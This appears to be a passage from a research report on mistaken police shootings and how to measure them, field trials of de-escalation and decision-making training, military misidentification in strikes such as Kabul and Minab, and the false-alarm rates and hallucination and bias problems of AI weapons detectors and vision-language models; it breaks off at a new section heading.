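| Police stops | 30 of 30,000 (0.1%) | 30 of 30,000 (0.1%) | None |
| Violent encounters | 30 of 600 (5%) | 30 of 400 (7.5%) | Against B |

Comparing shootings per resident ignores how often each group meets the police. Comparing shootings per stop corrects for that, but the police choose whom to stop. If they made half of group A's stops on suspicions too weak for them to have stopped a member of group B, and none of those stops led to a shooting, the extra stops would halve group A's rate of shootings per stop and hide a real difference. Comparing shootings per violent encounter leaves out the people who matter most here, such as a nonviolent man taking out a phone that an officer could mistake for a gun.

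Philadelphia's figures show a similar pattern. The city was about 44% Black and 36% White, according to WGBH (2015), so Black residents were about seven times as likely as White residents to be suspects in a police shooting. But Fachner and Carter also found more police shootings in districts with more gun crime and homicide, which is a reason to use violence rather than population as the benchmark.

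The higher share of unarmed people among White suspects who were shot could arise without any difference in treatment, so it does not establish that officers held back more with Black suspects. For example, an officer might apply the same threshold to everyone, shooting 84% of armed suspects and 16% of unarmed suspects regardless of race. If 50% of the Black suspects and 36% of the White suspects this officer faces are armed, then 16% of the Black suspects shot and 25% of the White suspects shot will be unarmed, the same percentages as in Philadelphia.

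National arguments depend on the same choice. An opinion article hosted by Oglethorpe University (2024) reports that about a quarter of the 1,004 people American police fatally shot in 2019 were Black, and argues that this is less than crime rates would predict. Fagan (2020) compared killings in similar circumstances and found that police were more than twice as likely to kill Black suspects as others, even when nothing obvious about the encounter would make deadly force reasonable. In California, adjusting for the reason for a stop and whether the person was armed narrows the gap in police use of force against Black people but does not close it, according to PPIC's *State reforms have improved transparency in policing*.

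Comparing similar encounters is better than comparing populations, but the results still depend on whom police stopped and how officers described those encounters. The records do not establish whether officers use a lower firing threshold for Black people. In Philadelphia, mistakes mostly affected Black people, who were 25 of the 29 people involved in threat perception failures.

### Encounters in which nobody fired

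A false-alarm rate needs a different denominator, the number of harmless people who made a sudden movement or produced an object in front of an officer. Nearly all of them go unhurt, so they don't appear in shooting databases. The Philadelphia officers' 29 errors in those seven years would be a false-alarm rate of 1% if they faced 2,900 such people, but 0.01% if they faced 290,000. Without that count, a company that says its armed robot makes fewer mistakes than the police has no reliable human rate to compare it with.

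California collects more data than most places, including whether officers thought a person was armed. Officers perceived 337 of the 633 civilians in the state's 2025 records as armed, and 279 of the 633 were confirmed to be armed, according to the California Department of Justice's *Use of Force Incident Reporting 2025* (2026). So at least 58 people whom officers thought were armed had no confirmed weapon, and the number is higher if officers had thought some of the 279 were unarmed. The same calculation for 2024 gives at least 44 (California Department of Justice, 2025).

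But these records also leave out cases of restraint, because they cover only incidents in which an officer fired a gun or someone suffered serious injury or death, according to the UC Santa Cruz Police Department's *Use of Force Incident Report Data*. Studies of deaths also leave out the shootings that suspects survive. *Civilians Killed by Police in 2015* looked for signs of threat perception failure in 990 fatal shootings, but only 23% of the suspects in Philadelphia police shootings died. If departments logged every time an officer pointed a gun at someone, and kept the camera footage, researchers could begin to count the encounters in which officers correctly held fire.

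### Misidentification in air strikes

Estimates of how often air crews mistake civilians for fighters depend heavily on who investigates. In 2021 Azmat Khan of The New York Times obtained more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties, mostly from the air war against Islamic State. The military had cited misidentification in 4% of cases. At the sites the newspaper visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17% of incidents, and those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries. The visited sites were not a random sample, but assessors who rely on the same video that misled the attackers can easily repeat the mistake.

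An American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport, and intelligence reports suggested that another attack might involve a white Toyota Corolla. The military followed Ahmadi's white Corolla for about eight hours, and the people watching mistook the water containers he loaded for explosives.

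The Pentagon defended the strike at first and admitted the mistake on 17 September. The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, found no violation of the law of war and attributed the error partly to confirmation bias and poor communication. Video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, though Said considered the child easy to miss.

Extra time helps only if someone uses it to look for evidence that the suspicion is wrong. In the simulator experiments, people made fewer errors of both kinds when they had more time. The people watching Ahmadi had eight hours, but the strike still killed him because they interpreted each thing he did in light of the original warning. Taylor's dispatch experiment produced a similar effect within seconds.

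### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the town of Minab. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, according to the American television station KEYT. Other counts are lower.

The US government has confirmed very little. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he was not certain who was responsible and would accept the Pentagon's findings, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the findings. Members of Congress demanded them that month, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). The Pentagon had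 not published them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). At the end of that month, families testified at a first civil court hearing in Tehran, according to *‘They never came home’* (2026), a report by the Iranian state outlet Press TV. Their testimony can help establish who died, but it cannot explain why American planners chose the building.

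Everything public about the cause therefore comes from unnamed officials and evidence that reporters gathered. The best-supported explanation is outdated intelligence. WRTV reported, citing a person familiar with the preliminary finding, that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had used coordinates based on old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* adds that public information showed a school at the site and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

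According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources also told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck the old intelligence. The warnings were built into the Pentagon's software for developing targets. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. When asked about faults in its databases, the Defense Intelligence Agency did not address them directly and said its analysts were thorough.

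AI's role is the most disputed part. According to the newsletter article *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), Bloomberg's sources in the unreleased review listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. The headline is stronger than the article's text, since the Pentagon has not publicly blamed anything. Semafor's sources blame people instead. Palantir, which makes the Maven targeting software, says no evidence shows that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators were examining whether AI models or other data tools had contributed. It also reported that Anthropic's language model Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create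 targets.

These accounts can all be partly true. Semafor reports that Maven reduces hours or days of planning to minutes. If the software correctly copied an old record, it did not cause the error, but its speed might have removed the time an analyst would have needed to notice the new walls. Without the Pentagon's findings, outsiders cannot tell whether that happened or whether people would have skipped the check anyway.

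If the reports of outdated intelligence are right, the missiles hit the building that planners had selected, and the error was in a database. A sharper camera on the missile or a stricter threshold at launch would not have corrected it. Confidence that a building is military should fall as the information about it ages, so a system that assigns the same confidence to a record several years old as to one from last week is badly calibrated, even if it classifies images accurately.

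### From the simulator to the street

Researchers can count correct decisions to hold fire in a simulator, so it matters whether behaviour there predicts behaviour on duty. James and colleagues argue that simulators are a good proxy because police departments rely on them for training and participants react physically far more strongly than one would expect from people in no danger. They also cite a 2005 Canadian report that found simulation effective for teaching decision-making skills. This evidence suggests that simulators are convincing and useful, but it does not establish that the officers who shoot a man holding a phone in a simulator are the same ones who would do so on duty.

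Testing that directly would take an enormous study. Philadelphia had about 6,500 officers and 29 threat perception failures in seven years, or roughly one a year for every 1,600 officers. At that rate, the 659 officers in the Milwaukee simulator experiment would have about one mistaken shooting every two and a half years, so researchers would have to follow them for decades to learn whether their simulator scores predicted such shootings. Field trials of training can test it indirectly by measuring changes in how officers use force on duty.

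Police marksmanship gives a rough idea of how far performance can drop outside a test. Philadelphia recruits had to score 75 on a 50-round range course to qualify, but in real shootings 18% of officers' shots hit the suspect. A shooting range is much calmer than a good simulator, so performance may drop less from simulator to street than from range to street, but we can't assume that error rates will stay the same.

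The direction of an effect may carry over from experiments to real encounters better than its size. In Philadelphia, threat perception failures made up a larger share of shootings when the suspect was Black, which fits the Milwaukee results better than the Spokane ones, though the numbers are small and the denominators differ. Taylor designed his dispatch scene to be ambiguous, and most encounters with someone holding a phone are not, so his error rates don't show how often officers make such errors on patrol. The increase in errors after a false report of a gun is more useful, because both groups faced the same scene.

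## Which training and tactics reduce wrongful force

Departments that want fewer wrongful shootings usually start by training their officers, and since 2019 researchers have tested several courses in large field trials. The researchers counted many kinds of recorded force, most of it far less severe than a shooting. No trial was large enough to measure an effect on shootings, and none separated mistaken force from justified force. But unlike simulator tests, these trials can show whether a course changes what officers do on duty.

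### The Chicago trial

The course most relevant to mistakes of fact is Situational Decision-Making, or Sit-D, which teaches officers to question their first impression. Dube, MacArthur and Shah (2023), in *A Cognitive View of Policing*, tested it with 2,070 Chicago officers, nearly a fifth of the department. They randomly assigned 1,059 officers to the course, which ran from March 2020 to February 2021 with a long break for the pandemic. The remaining 1,011 took the department's other courses.

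Sit-D has four sessions of four hours each, usually several weeks apart, with about 16 officers and four trainers in the room. Officers learn five steps:

1. Recognise situations that provoke stress or anger, such as someone refusing to show identification.
2. Calm down, for example with breathing exercises.
3. Think of more than one explanation for what is happening.
4. Think of more than one way to respond.
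5. Consider the consequences of each response.

Officers also learn names for common errors, or "thinking traps". Catastrophising is assuming the worst outcome, the confirmation trap is looking only for evidence that supports a first guess, and anchoring is failing to update as a situation changes. In the "camera view" exercise, they describe a scene using only what a camera would record, such as a man reaching into his coat, and leave out inferences, such as that he means harm.

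Seven exercises use recorded radio calls. Officers prepare as if they were driving to the scene, listing what they might find and what they could still learn on the way. This comes close to directly countering priming, because officers treat the dispatcher's report as one possibility among several. The last two sessions are all practical scenarios, many in a simulator. In one, a man climbs out of a dumpster and quickly pulls either a weapon or a screwdriver from his coat, depending on the version. Afterwards, trainers ask what evidence the officers relied on and what else could have explained it.

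Four months after the training, 1,696 of the officers took tests at the police academy. In one, they watched a driver jump out of his car as soon as police stopped him and run to open a rear door. Small details showed he had stopped near a hospital. About 58% of untrained officers suggested he might need help, and the share was six percentage points higher among trained officers. In another test, officers judged ambiguous photographs, such as one of a person cutting a lock off a bicycle. Trained officers remembered slightly more of the details that contradicted their own conclusion. They also decided faster, so considering alternatives did not slow them down.

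People may also answer differently when they know they are being watched. In the photograph test, untrained officers saw a crime in 49% of the pictures of White people but in only 36% of otherwise identical pictures of Black people. Dube and colleagues suspect that officers gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The Spokane officers who shot so few unarmed Black suspects in a simulator may have changed their behavior for the same reason.

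In the simulator tests, trained officers shot people who posed a direct threat about six percentage points more often than untrained officers did, and shot other people about equally often. This suggests that trained officers were better at telling the two groups apart. But the paper describes the other people in this comparison as a homeowner carrying a gun and a man pointing a gun at his wife's head. Some officers also met a man who pulled out a phone, but the description does not include him, so the result provides little evidence about phones mistaken for guns. Trained officers had also had more practice in the simulator, which could explain some of the difference.

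On duty, untrained officers recorded 38 uses of non-lethal force per 1,000 officers per month, and trained officers recorded about nine, or 23%, fewer. The paper's standard error gives a 95% confidence interval from a 47% reduction to no change. Trained officers also made 23% fewer arrests for offences such as disorderly conduct and disobeying an officer. Their other activity, including traffic stops and gun recoveries, did not change measurably, so they were not simply avoiding work. They took 49% fewer days off for injury, with an interval from 19% to 78%.

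These results cover the first four months after training. In months five to eight, the estimated effect on force was almost exactly zero. In months nine to twelve, the estimate was again a reduction, but it was not statistically significant. The average reduction over the year was only 12%, but the estimates are too imprecise to show when the effect faded, or even whether it did. Dube and colleagues conclude that officers would need refresher training.

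The trial measured non-lethal force, not shootings. Summaries often omit this distinction. The University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Situational Decision-Making (Sit-D)*, for example, describes officers as "23% less likely to use force". Only 20 incidents of lethal force occurred among the 2,070 officers in the year after training. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 23% fall in events that rare, researchers would need to follow two groups of this size for about 25 years. Detecting the same fall in mistake-of-fact shootings, at Philadelphia's rate, would take about 400 years.

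Dube and colleagues designed the course they evaluated, and their count of uses of force comes from reports that officers have to file. A trained officer might become less inclined to report a minor struggle. The fall in injury days is reassuring because attendance records are harder to influence, but the analysis plan did not include injuries. The trial's registry entry does list injuries as a primary outcome, but the researchers filed the entry in July 2023, more than two years after the training ended.

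In 2024 an Ohio task force recommended adding Sit-D to police training statewide, and the state's training commission unanimously approved the recommendation, according to J-PAL's *A Cognitive Training to Improve Police Decision-Making* (2025). The case for adopting Sit-D rests on one trial in one city, and the interval around the estimated effect only just reaches zero. That is good evidence by the standards of police training, but a second trial by researchers who did not design the course would be more useful than further analysis of the first.

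### De-escalation in Louisville and Indianapolis

De-escalation courses teach officers to calm encounters so that they do not need to use force. One widely used course, Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) from the Police Executive Research Forum, covers people who are behaving erratically and are unarmed or carrying something other than a firearm, such as a knife. It therefore addresses errors of judgement, such as shooting someone who is threatening only self-harm, more directly than errors of perception, such as mistaking a phone for a gun.

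In 2019, 1,049 officers in Louisville, Kentucky, took the two-day de-escalation course. Researchers used a stepped-wedge design, in which all officers were trained, but in random order, so that trained officers could be compared with those still waiting. Use of force fell by 28%, injuries to citizens by 26% and injuries to officers by 36%, according to *Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) De-escalation Training*, an entry in CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of evaluated programmes. The entry gives no confidence intervals but describes all three falls as statistically significant.

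That significance depends heavily on the statistical model. The researchers sorted the city's nine patrol divisions into three groups and randomised only the order in which the groups trained. Three groups can be arranged in six orders, so a test based on the random order alone could not give a p-value below one in six. The study followed each division for 8 to 12 months after training, but the last group finished training in November 2019. From then until the study ended in April 2020, no untrained divisions were left for comparison, so it is hard to tell a lasting effect from a citywide change.

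A second trial makes the Louisville result more believable. Engel, Corsaro and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) Training*, studied 1,563 Indianapolis officers who took a shortened, eight-hour version without practice scenarios. They found that the number of people subjected to force fell by 19.6% and the number injured by 25.2%, more than a drop in arrests could explain.

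Surprisingly, a course half as long and without practice did almost as well. The department was promoting de-escalation through other training and policies at the same time, which may have strengthened the course. Immediately after the course, 69% of officers found it useful, but four months later only 54% did, and many of their attitudes towards force had returned to where they started. Only about a third of the patrol officers surveyed at four months replied, so these figures are rough.

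### The English trial

An English trial provides even less evidence about shootings, because police in England rarely carry guns, but it has the narrowest margin of error for force in general. Sanders, Bancroft and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Training on Use of Force by Police*, followed 1,843 officers in Avon and Somerset for 100 weeks. All of them took a new two-day course during the last 52 weeks.

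Older police courses in England used repetitive drills to make physical techniques automatic. The new course used five role plays: a custody suite, a domestic incident, a street fight, a stop and search, and a vulnerable person. Officers took turns playing the officer, the member of the public and an observer. The amount of resistance changed each time, so they could not learn one correct response to a scene. They could also pause or rewind the action.

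In a typical week, 11.2% of untrained officers used force at least once. Training reduced that share by between 8.0% and 10.9%, depending on how the model handled changes over time. The standard errors give 95% intervals of about 3% to 13% for the smaller estimate and 6% to 16% for the larger one. An officer's chance of being involved in injuring a member of the public in a given week fell by a third.

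The order of training was not truly random, because each officer trained when their annual refresher was due. Officers who trained later had used very slightly less force beforehand, but the analysis compared each officer with their own earlier record. Everyone had taken the course by the end, so Sanders and colleagues could not measure whether its effect faded.

A bigger worry is that officers recorded their own force, so the reduction could reflect less reporting rather than less force. More than a quarter of the recorded uses were handcuffings of people who did not resist, which an officer could easily forget to record. If reporting had slipped, these should have fallen more than slightly, but most of the reduction was in physical force such as restraints and strikes. Two of the trial's five authors worked for the College of Policing, the professional body that developed the course and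 helped to fund the study.

### Better communication without less force

Officers in Virginia Beach became better communicators after a de-escalation course but did not use less force. McLean, Bussey and colleagues (2026), in *Police de-escalation training and its effects on communication*, randomly assigned officers to the course and then coded body-camera footage to see whether they used what it taught. Most earlier evaluations did not include this check, so a null result could mean that officers had ignored the training.

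Nix, one of the researchers, suggests in *Does De-Escalation Training Actually Reduce Police Use of Force?* that force depends on many things besides communication, including the threat and the kinds of calls officers answer. Nix adds that force is rare, so changes are hard to detect. Even with 2,070 officers, the Chicago estimate had a margin of error of plus or minus 23 percentage points, so a trial in a smaller department could easily fail to detect a 10% fall. McLean and colleagues may therefore be too quick to advise departments to look elsewhere for ways to reduce force.

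The result fits an earlier trial of a course on social interaction. In McLean, Rojek and colleagues (2020), *Randomized Controlled Trial of Social Interaction Police Training*, trained officers placed more importance on fair communication in a hypothetical encounter, but official reports gave no evidence of a change in force. Better communication might not prevent a mistake-of-fact shooting. When a man pulls a phone from his jacket and points it at an officer, as in Taylor's dispatch experiment, the officer has no time to talk.

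A wider review, *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings* (Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues, 2025), suggests that effects will be modest. It combined 18 studies of police reforms, more than half about body cameras. On average, force fell by 11%, with an interval from a 25% fall to a 5% rise. The expected range for a new reform was wider, from a 35% fall to a 22% rise. The clearest reduction came from two trials in which officers or departments had volunteered. A department that makes a course compulsory may therefore get less from it than those trials suggest, though the difference between voluntary and compulsory programmes was not statistically significant.

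### Whether trained officers took more risk

The field trials do not support the fear that de-escalation exposes officers to more ordinary injuries. The Niskanen Center's *Reassessing police de-escalation training* explains that some critics think it endangers officers by encouraging slower and less effective responses.

| Trial | Officers trained | Change in recorded force | Change in officer injuries | Was there an untrained group throughout? |
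|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago (Dube and colleagues) | 1,059 assigned | −23% | −49% (days off) | Yes, for a year |
| Louisville (CrimeSolutions) | 1,049 | −28% | −36% | No |
| Indianapolis (Engel and colleagues) | 1,563 | −20% | No significant rise | No |
| Avon and Somerset (Sanders and colleagues) | 1,843 | −8% to −11% | No significant change | No |

The English figures are precise enough to make a large increase in officer injuries unlikely, although "no significant change" in a small trial would not rule one out. The best estimate was a 28% fall, with an interval from a 60% fall to a 3% rise. The College of Policing also found no evidence that officers had become less willing to step in physically when someone was at risk, according to Police Professional's *New public and personal safety training introduced*.

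Injury counts are still an incomplete measure of misses. Chicago's figures include injuries from car crashes and falls, and a decrease in those would not mean that officers handled armed people better. An officer who hesitates may also leave a bystander exposed, and none of these counts include bystanders. The trials had too few gunfights to show whether trained officers fire too late at a real gunman. Researchers checked this only in the simulator, where the trained officers in Chicago shot more of the people who posed a direct threat.

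### Practice in stopping and staying calm

A course can also train people to hold back at the last moment before a shot. In a go/no-go task, people respond quickly to most pictures but must not respond to a certain kind. In a stop-signal task, they must stop a response they have already begun when they get a signal. Psychologists often model stopping as a race between two processes in the brain, one producing the movement and the other cancelling it.

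Under the race model, such practice might help, but only to a limited extent. If firing takes 380 milliseconds, the average for officers with aimed guns in the reaction-time experiment, and cancelling a shot takes 200, an officer has to recognise a phone within the first 180. Practice that made cancelling 20 milliseconds faster would give the officer only 20 milliseconds more. An officer who starts with the gun lowered gains the time it takes to raise it, which is probably much longer.

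Psychologists including Adam Biggs, whose experiments on stress and threat ratings were described earlier, have studied this kind of practice in simulated shooting. None of the field trials tested it separately, so how it affects shooting decisions on duty is unknown. A fair test would count failures to shoot real threats as well as wrongful shootings.

The share of threatening scenes in a drill also affects what officers learn. On a shooting range where every target is hostile, they get no practice in holding fire. Nearly everyone they meet on patrol is harmless, so a drill with a realistic share of threats would take days to produce one. About 60% of the Sit-D scenarios were threatening, and Dube and colleagues chose a mixture partly so that officers would not learn to overlook danger. That is a sensible compromise for practice, but an officer who expected the same share of threats on the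 street would set the threshold for firing far too low.

Breathing exercises and other ways of controlling physiological arousal are meant to counter the effects of fear. If fear lowers the firing threshold, as the pellet-cannon experiment suggested, breathing exercises should reduce false alarms. The College of Policing's *References quoted in this guidance* (2020) lists a randomised trial of a training method for force decisions, published by Andersen and Gustafsberg in 2016.

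The field evidence for calming techniques is indirect. Sit-D includes 18 breathing exercises, some of which officers do while listening to a recording of the 2016 Dallas ambush. Four months later, trained officers reported using deep breathing more often under stress. But Dube and colleagues acknowledge that officers may have said what the researchers hoped to hear, and nobody measured their heart rates. Since every trained officer also learned to look for alternative explanations, the trial cannot show how much the breathing contributed.

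### Distance, cover and a lowered gun

Officers can often create time before they must decide. ICAT teaches them to take a "tactical pause" to plan when it is safe to do so, and to move to maintain a "reactionary gap", which is enough distance to react. The National Policing Institute also recommends using distance and cover to create time and options.

Distance helps most against knives, because it gives the officer more time. Someone running at five metres a second takes 1.4 seconds to cover seven metres and 2.8 seconds to cover fourteen. Distance offers much less protection from a bullet, so an officer who may be facing a gun needs cover, such as a wall or the engine block of a car. Moving back also makes it harder to see what the person is holding, since a phone looks half as large at twice the distance.

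No field trial has isolated the effect of distance or cover. In Indianapolis, 77% of officers who described a recent encounter with a person in crisis said they had often or frequently used distance, and most who used it considered it effective. This shows that officers find the tactic practical, but they could not know what would have happened without it. In a trial in Tempe, Arizona, trained officers spent longer at encounters involving force and were less likely to injure people, with no increase in their own risk (Orosco, White and Watts, 2025, *Can De-escalation Training Reduce Use of Force and Injuries to Citizens*). Longer encounters fit the idea that time helps, but the extra time could be a result of better communication as well as a cause of fewer injuries.

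The best evidence for any of these tactics is still Taylor's simulator experiment, in which lowering the gun more than halved mistaken shootings. The experiment measured that error directly, and the effect was far larger than any that training courses produced on duty, though the scenario was designed to cause mistakes. Lowering the gun also puts the officer at more risk when the suspect is armed, because the officer has to raise it before firing. That delay is much less dangerous behind cover, which is a reason to teach the two tactics together.

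### Information, interpretation, threshold and time

The interventions change different parts of the decision, so a department should choose among them based on the errors its officers make. Sit-D mainly changes how officers interpret a situation. An officer who hears that a man has a gun, and then asks what else the man might be holding, has no new information but relies less on the first explanation. This would help most when a movement is ambiguous and the object is still out of sight, as when Amadou Diallo reached for his wallet.

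Calming exercises and practice in stopping an action mainly affect an officer's threshold for shooting, or the ability to act on a change of mind. They make most sense for officers who recognise harmless people well in calm conditions but shoot them under stress. They would help officers less if they cannot tell a phone from a gun even when calm.

Distance, cover and a lowered gun give officers more time and a chance to get better evidence. They are the most promising option when an officer has to identify a phone or other visible object, because they can reduce both kinds of error. They are also the easiest to apply to machines, which can wait behind cover without risking an officer's life. ICAT combines these tactics with communication, which, unlike the other methods, works by changing what the other person does.

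None of these courses changes the information that reaches officers. They train the officer who hears "man with a gun", but not the dispatcher who left out that the gun was "probably fake". In Taylor's dispatch experiment, accurately reporting a phone reduced mistaken shootings by a larger proportion than any course or tactic described here. A department could test this cheaply by having dispatchers pass on callers' doubts during randomly chosen shifts, then comparing how often officers draw or point their guns on those shifts and on others. Officers draw their guns much more often than they fire them, so the trial could give an answer in months.

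## How current AI systems misjudge threats

Some warnings that reach officers now begin with software instead of a caller. Gun detectors search camera footage only for guns, while vision-language models can describe a whole scene and answer questions about it in ordinary words. Researchers also test language models as planners that choose what a robot or an army does next. Hundreds of schools already use gun detectors, but researchers have published far more measurements of the planners.

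### From a video frame to an alert

A camera-based gun detector analyses footage from the security cameras a building already has. As Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* and Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, explain, the American suppliers ZeroEyes and Omnilert use similar steps:

1. The software picks out the objects in a video frame and labels them, for example as a dog, a person or a gun.
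2. It estimates how likely a possible gun is to be a threat.
3. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the software sends the image to a human reviewer.
4. If the reviewer confirms the gun, an alert goes out.

Omnilert's staff pass confirmed alerts to school security, who decide whether to call the police, though the system can also notify chosen officers directly. At ZeroEyes, the whole process reportedly takes less than five seconds. Setting the threshold in step 3 involves the same trade-off as setting a firing threshold.

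An AI gun detector that uses no facial recognition could still have a higher false-alarm rate for dark hands than for light ones, and only a test would reveal it. ZeroEyes was therefore wrong to conclude, as it told Undark, that "there is no risk of bias based on skin color" because its platform uses no facial recognition.

### Why most alerts would be false

Suppose that one person in 100,000 who passes a camera is carrying a gun. The detector catches 99% of guns and gives a false alarm for 0.1% of unarmed people. Out of ten million people, 100 are armed, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags about 10,000 unarmed people. Only 99 of roughly 10,100 alerts are real, or about 1 in 100. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

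P(gun | alert) = (0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098

Catching more guns barely raises the share of alerts that are correct. Even a detector that caught all 100 guns would be right only about once in 100 alerts, because false alarms would still outnumber guns by 100 to one. A stricter threshold raises that share much more, but it also makes the detector miss more guns. The table assumes that the detector's scores follow the bell curves of signal detection theory, with a d′ of 5.4 throughout.

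| Threshold | Guns caught, of 100 | False alarms, per ten million people | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 99 | 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Stricter | 96 | 1,000 | 1 in 11 |
| Much stricter | 88 | 100 | About 1 in 2 |

This hypothetical detector is far better at its task than people were in the button-press experiments. Assuming bell curves this far into the tails is also generous, because real false alarms come from particular objects, such as the clarinet and the bag of chips that Undark mentions. An object that resembles a gun in one frame will probably resemble one in the next, so requiring a detection in several consecutive frames helps less than it would if the errors were independent.

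Suppliers can also make an error rate look small by counting frames instead of people. Baltimore County's schools connected their detector to more than 7,000 cameras, according to Matthews. If the software checked one frame a second from each camera over a seven-hour school day, it would examine about 176 million frames. With one error per million frames, the supplier could truthfully call the system 99.9999% accurate, but it would still produce about 176 false alarms a day before human review.

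An alert with a 1% chance of being right justifies a careful look at the picture, because the estimated probability of a gun is nearly a thousand times higher than it was before the alert. But it is not enough to justify telling officers that someone has a gun, given how strongly such a report affected the officers in Taylor's dispatch experiment.

### Misses and false alarms in schools

Omnilert's software was running at Antioch High School in Nashville on 22 January 2025, when a 17-year-old student, Solomon Henderson, opened fire in the cafeteria. He killed a 16-year-old student, wounded another and then shot himself. The software raised no alarm because, according to the company, no camera running gun detection had the weapon in view. Omnilert has since advised the district to turn the software on for every eligible camera.

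Better image recognition would not have prevented that miss. A supplier's detection rate normally covers only guns that a camera can see, but a school needs the rate for all guns. If 40 out of 100 attackers showed a weapon to a covered camera before firing, a detector that caught 99% of visible guns would give advance warning of about 40 of the 100 attacks. There is also little time to send an alert. Henderson fired ten shots in 17 seconds, so even if a camera had caught his first shot, an alert that took five seconds would have gone out when nearly a third of the shooting was over.

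Walk-through scanners can detect hidden guns but have other problems. Evolv, a Massachusetts company, makes scanners that use low-frequency electromagnetic fields and AI to classify what people are carrying under their clothes or in their bags. In October 2022 a student in Utica, New York, carried a seven-inch knife through one and later stabbed a classmate. School officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity setting, which doubled the false-alarm rate to 50%, according to Gizmodo.

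Evolv's sensitivity setting changes the threshold for an alarm, so turning it up did not make the scanner better at telling a knife from a laptop. With a false-alarm rate of 50%, an alarm can at most double the odds that someone has a weapon, even if the scanner never misses one. Staff would have to search half of the unarmed students every morning on weak evidence.

In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Evolv had falsely advertised that its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and give fewer false alarms than metal detectors. The complaint also described the scanners as less novel than the marketing suggested, since they detect only metal, as the digital-rights group EFF points out. Evolv agreed to a settlement that bans unsupported claims and lets some schools cancel their contracts, so no court tested the allegations. However, Evolv itself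 had told customers that a more sensitive setting, introduced in 2023, would still miss some knives and cause more false alarms.

In November 2026 a Pennsylvania high school switched off a detector that looks for hidden weapons by sensing how bodies and bags disturb Wi-Fi signals. It had kept flagging binders, metal water bottles and battery packs, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). The developer, CurvePoint, described the school as a test site and blamed environmental conditions. The hoped-for accuracy was 95%, but the superintendent said the system was "not near 95%".

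Even 95% accuracy would have been a poor target. In a school of 2,000 students, a 5% false-alarm rate means about 100 searches a day. A detector that never sounded an alarm would be more than 99.9% accurate on a day when one student brought a gun, because it would be right about the other 1,999. Accuracy is almost useless to a school as a measure when weapons are this rare, so a buyer should ask for the false-alarm rate and the miss rate separately.

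Schools can rarely get either number from an independent source. Undark found no independent, peer-reviewed study of how well any commercial AI weapons detector works. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told the magazine that the algorithms do well scientifically but their real-world success is still unknown. A Brazilian team that screened about 10,500 papers found only 13 about computer vision in schools and other public places.

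*Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) reports that one school district's system identified six real firearms. ZeroEyes reports more than 1,000 detections but counts fake guns together with real ones. These counts leave out the guns that the detectors missed, so we can't calculate a detector's sensitivity from them. For the same reason, the 99% and 0.1% in the worked example are assumptions.

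### Models that describe what they expect

A vision-language model could in principle do better than a detector because it can use the whole scene. For example, it might recognise that an object the detector labelled a gun is being carried by someone in a marching band. But these models are trained on large amounts of text as well as images, and their output can reflect patterns from that training instead of what the camera shows.

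*MIRAGE* (2026) tested models by asking about images without supplying any. The models described images that would fit their answers, and these descriptions looked no different from descriptions of real images. A reader therefore cannot tell that a model has invented what it describes by checking whether its explanation sounds specific.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) measured how often models give such answers when the image is blank or the wrong one. Before any correction, the rate ranged from 45% to 88% across versions of ten models. The paper attributes this to training that rewards right answers about the right image but never covers what to do with a wrong one. Retraining that included wrong images cut the rate to between 3% and 18%. It eliminated the problem for blank images, but the retrained models also declined to answer about some valid images.

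Most of the remaining errors involved wrong images of the right general type, which is awkward for security work. Retraining can handle the blank image from a dead camera, but a frozen camera or a mix-up between two corridors produces a plausible image of the wrong place or time, and a model may confidently describe the man in it.

Expectations can also override an image that the model has been given. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) tries to find the stage of processing where this happens by checking separately whether the model picks up the relevant object and whether it identifies how that object relates to the rest of the scene. Researchers can measure these steps directly in a model, which Taylor could not do with the officers in the dispatch experiment.

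An older example suggests that race can shape these expectations. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared models' descriptions of closely matched pictures of a person who might be about to play baseball or commit violence. One model, mPLUG-Owl, invented a handgun when the person was a Black man and a knife when the person was a white woman. Two invented weapons from one outdated model are too little evidence to establish an error rate. Psychologists have spent two decades testing whether people make the same kind of mistake.

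### A prompt that produced denials

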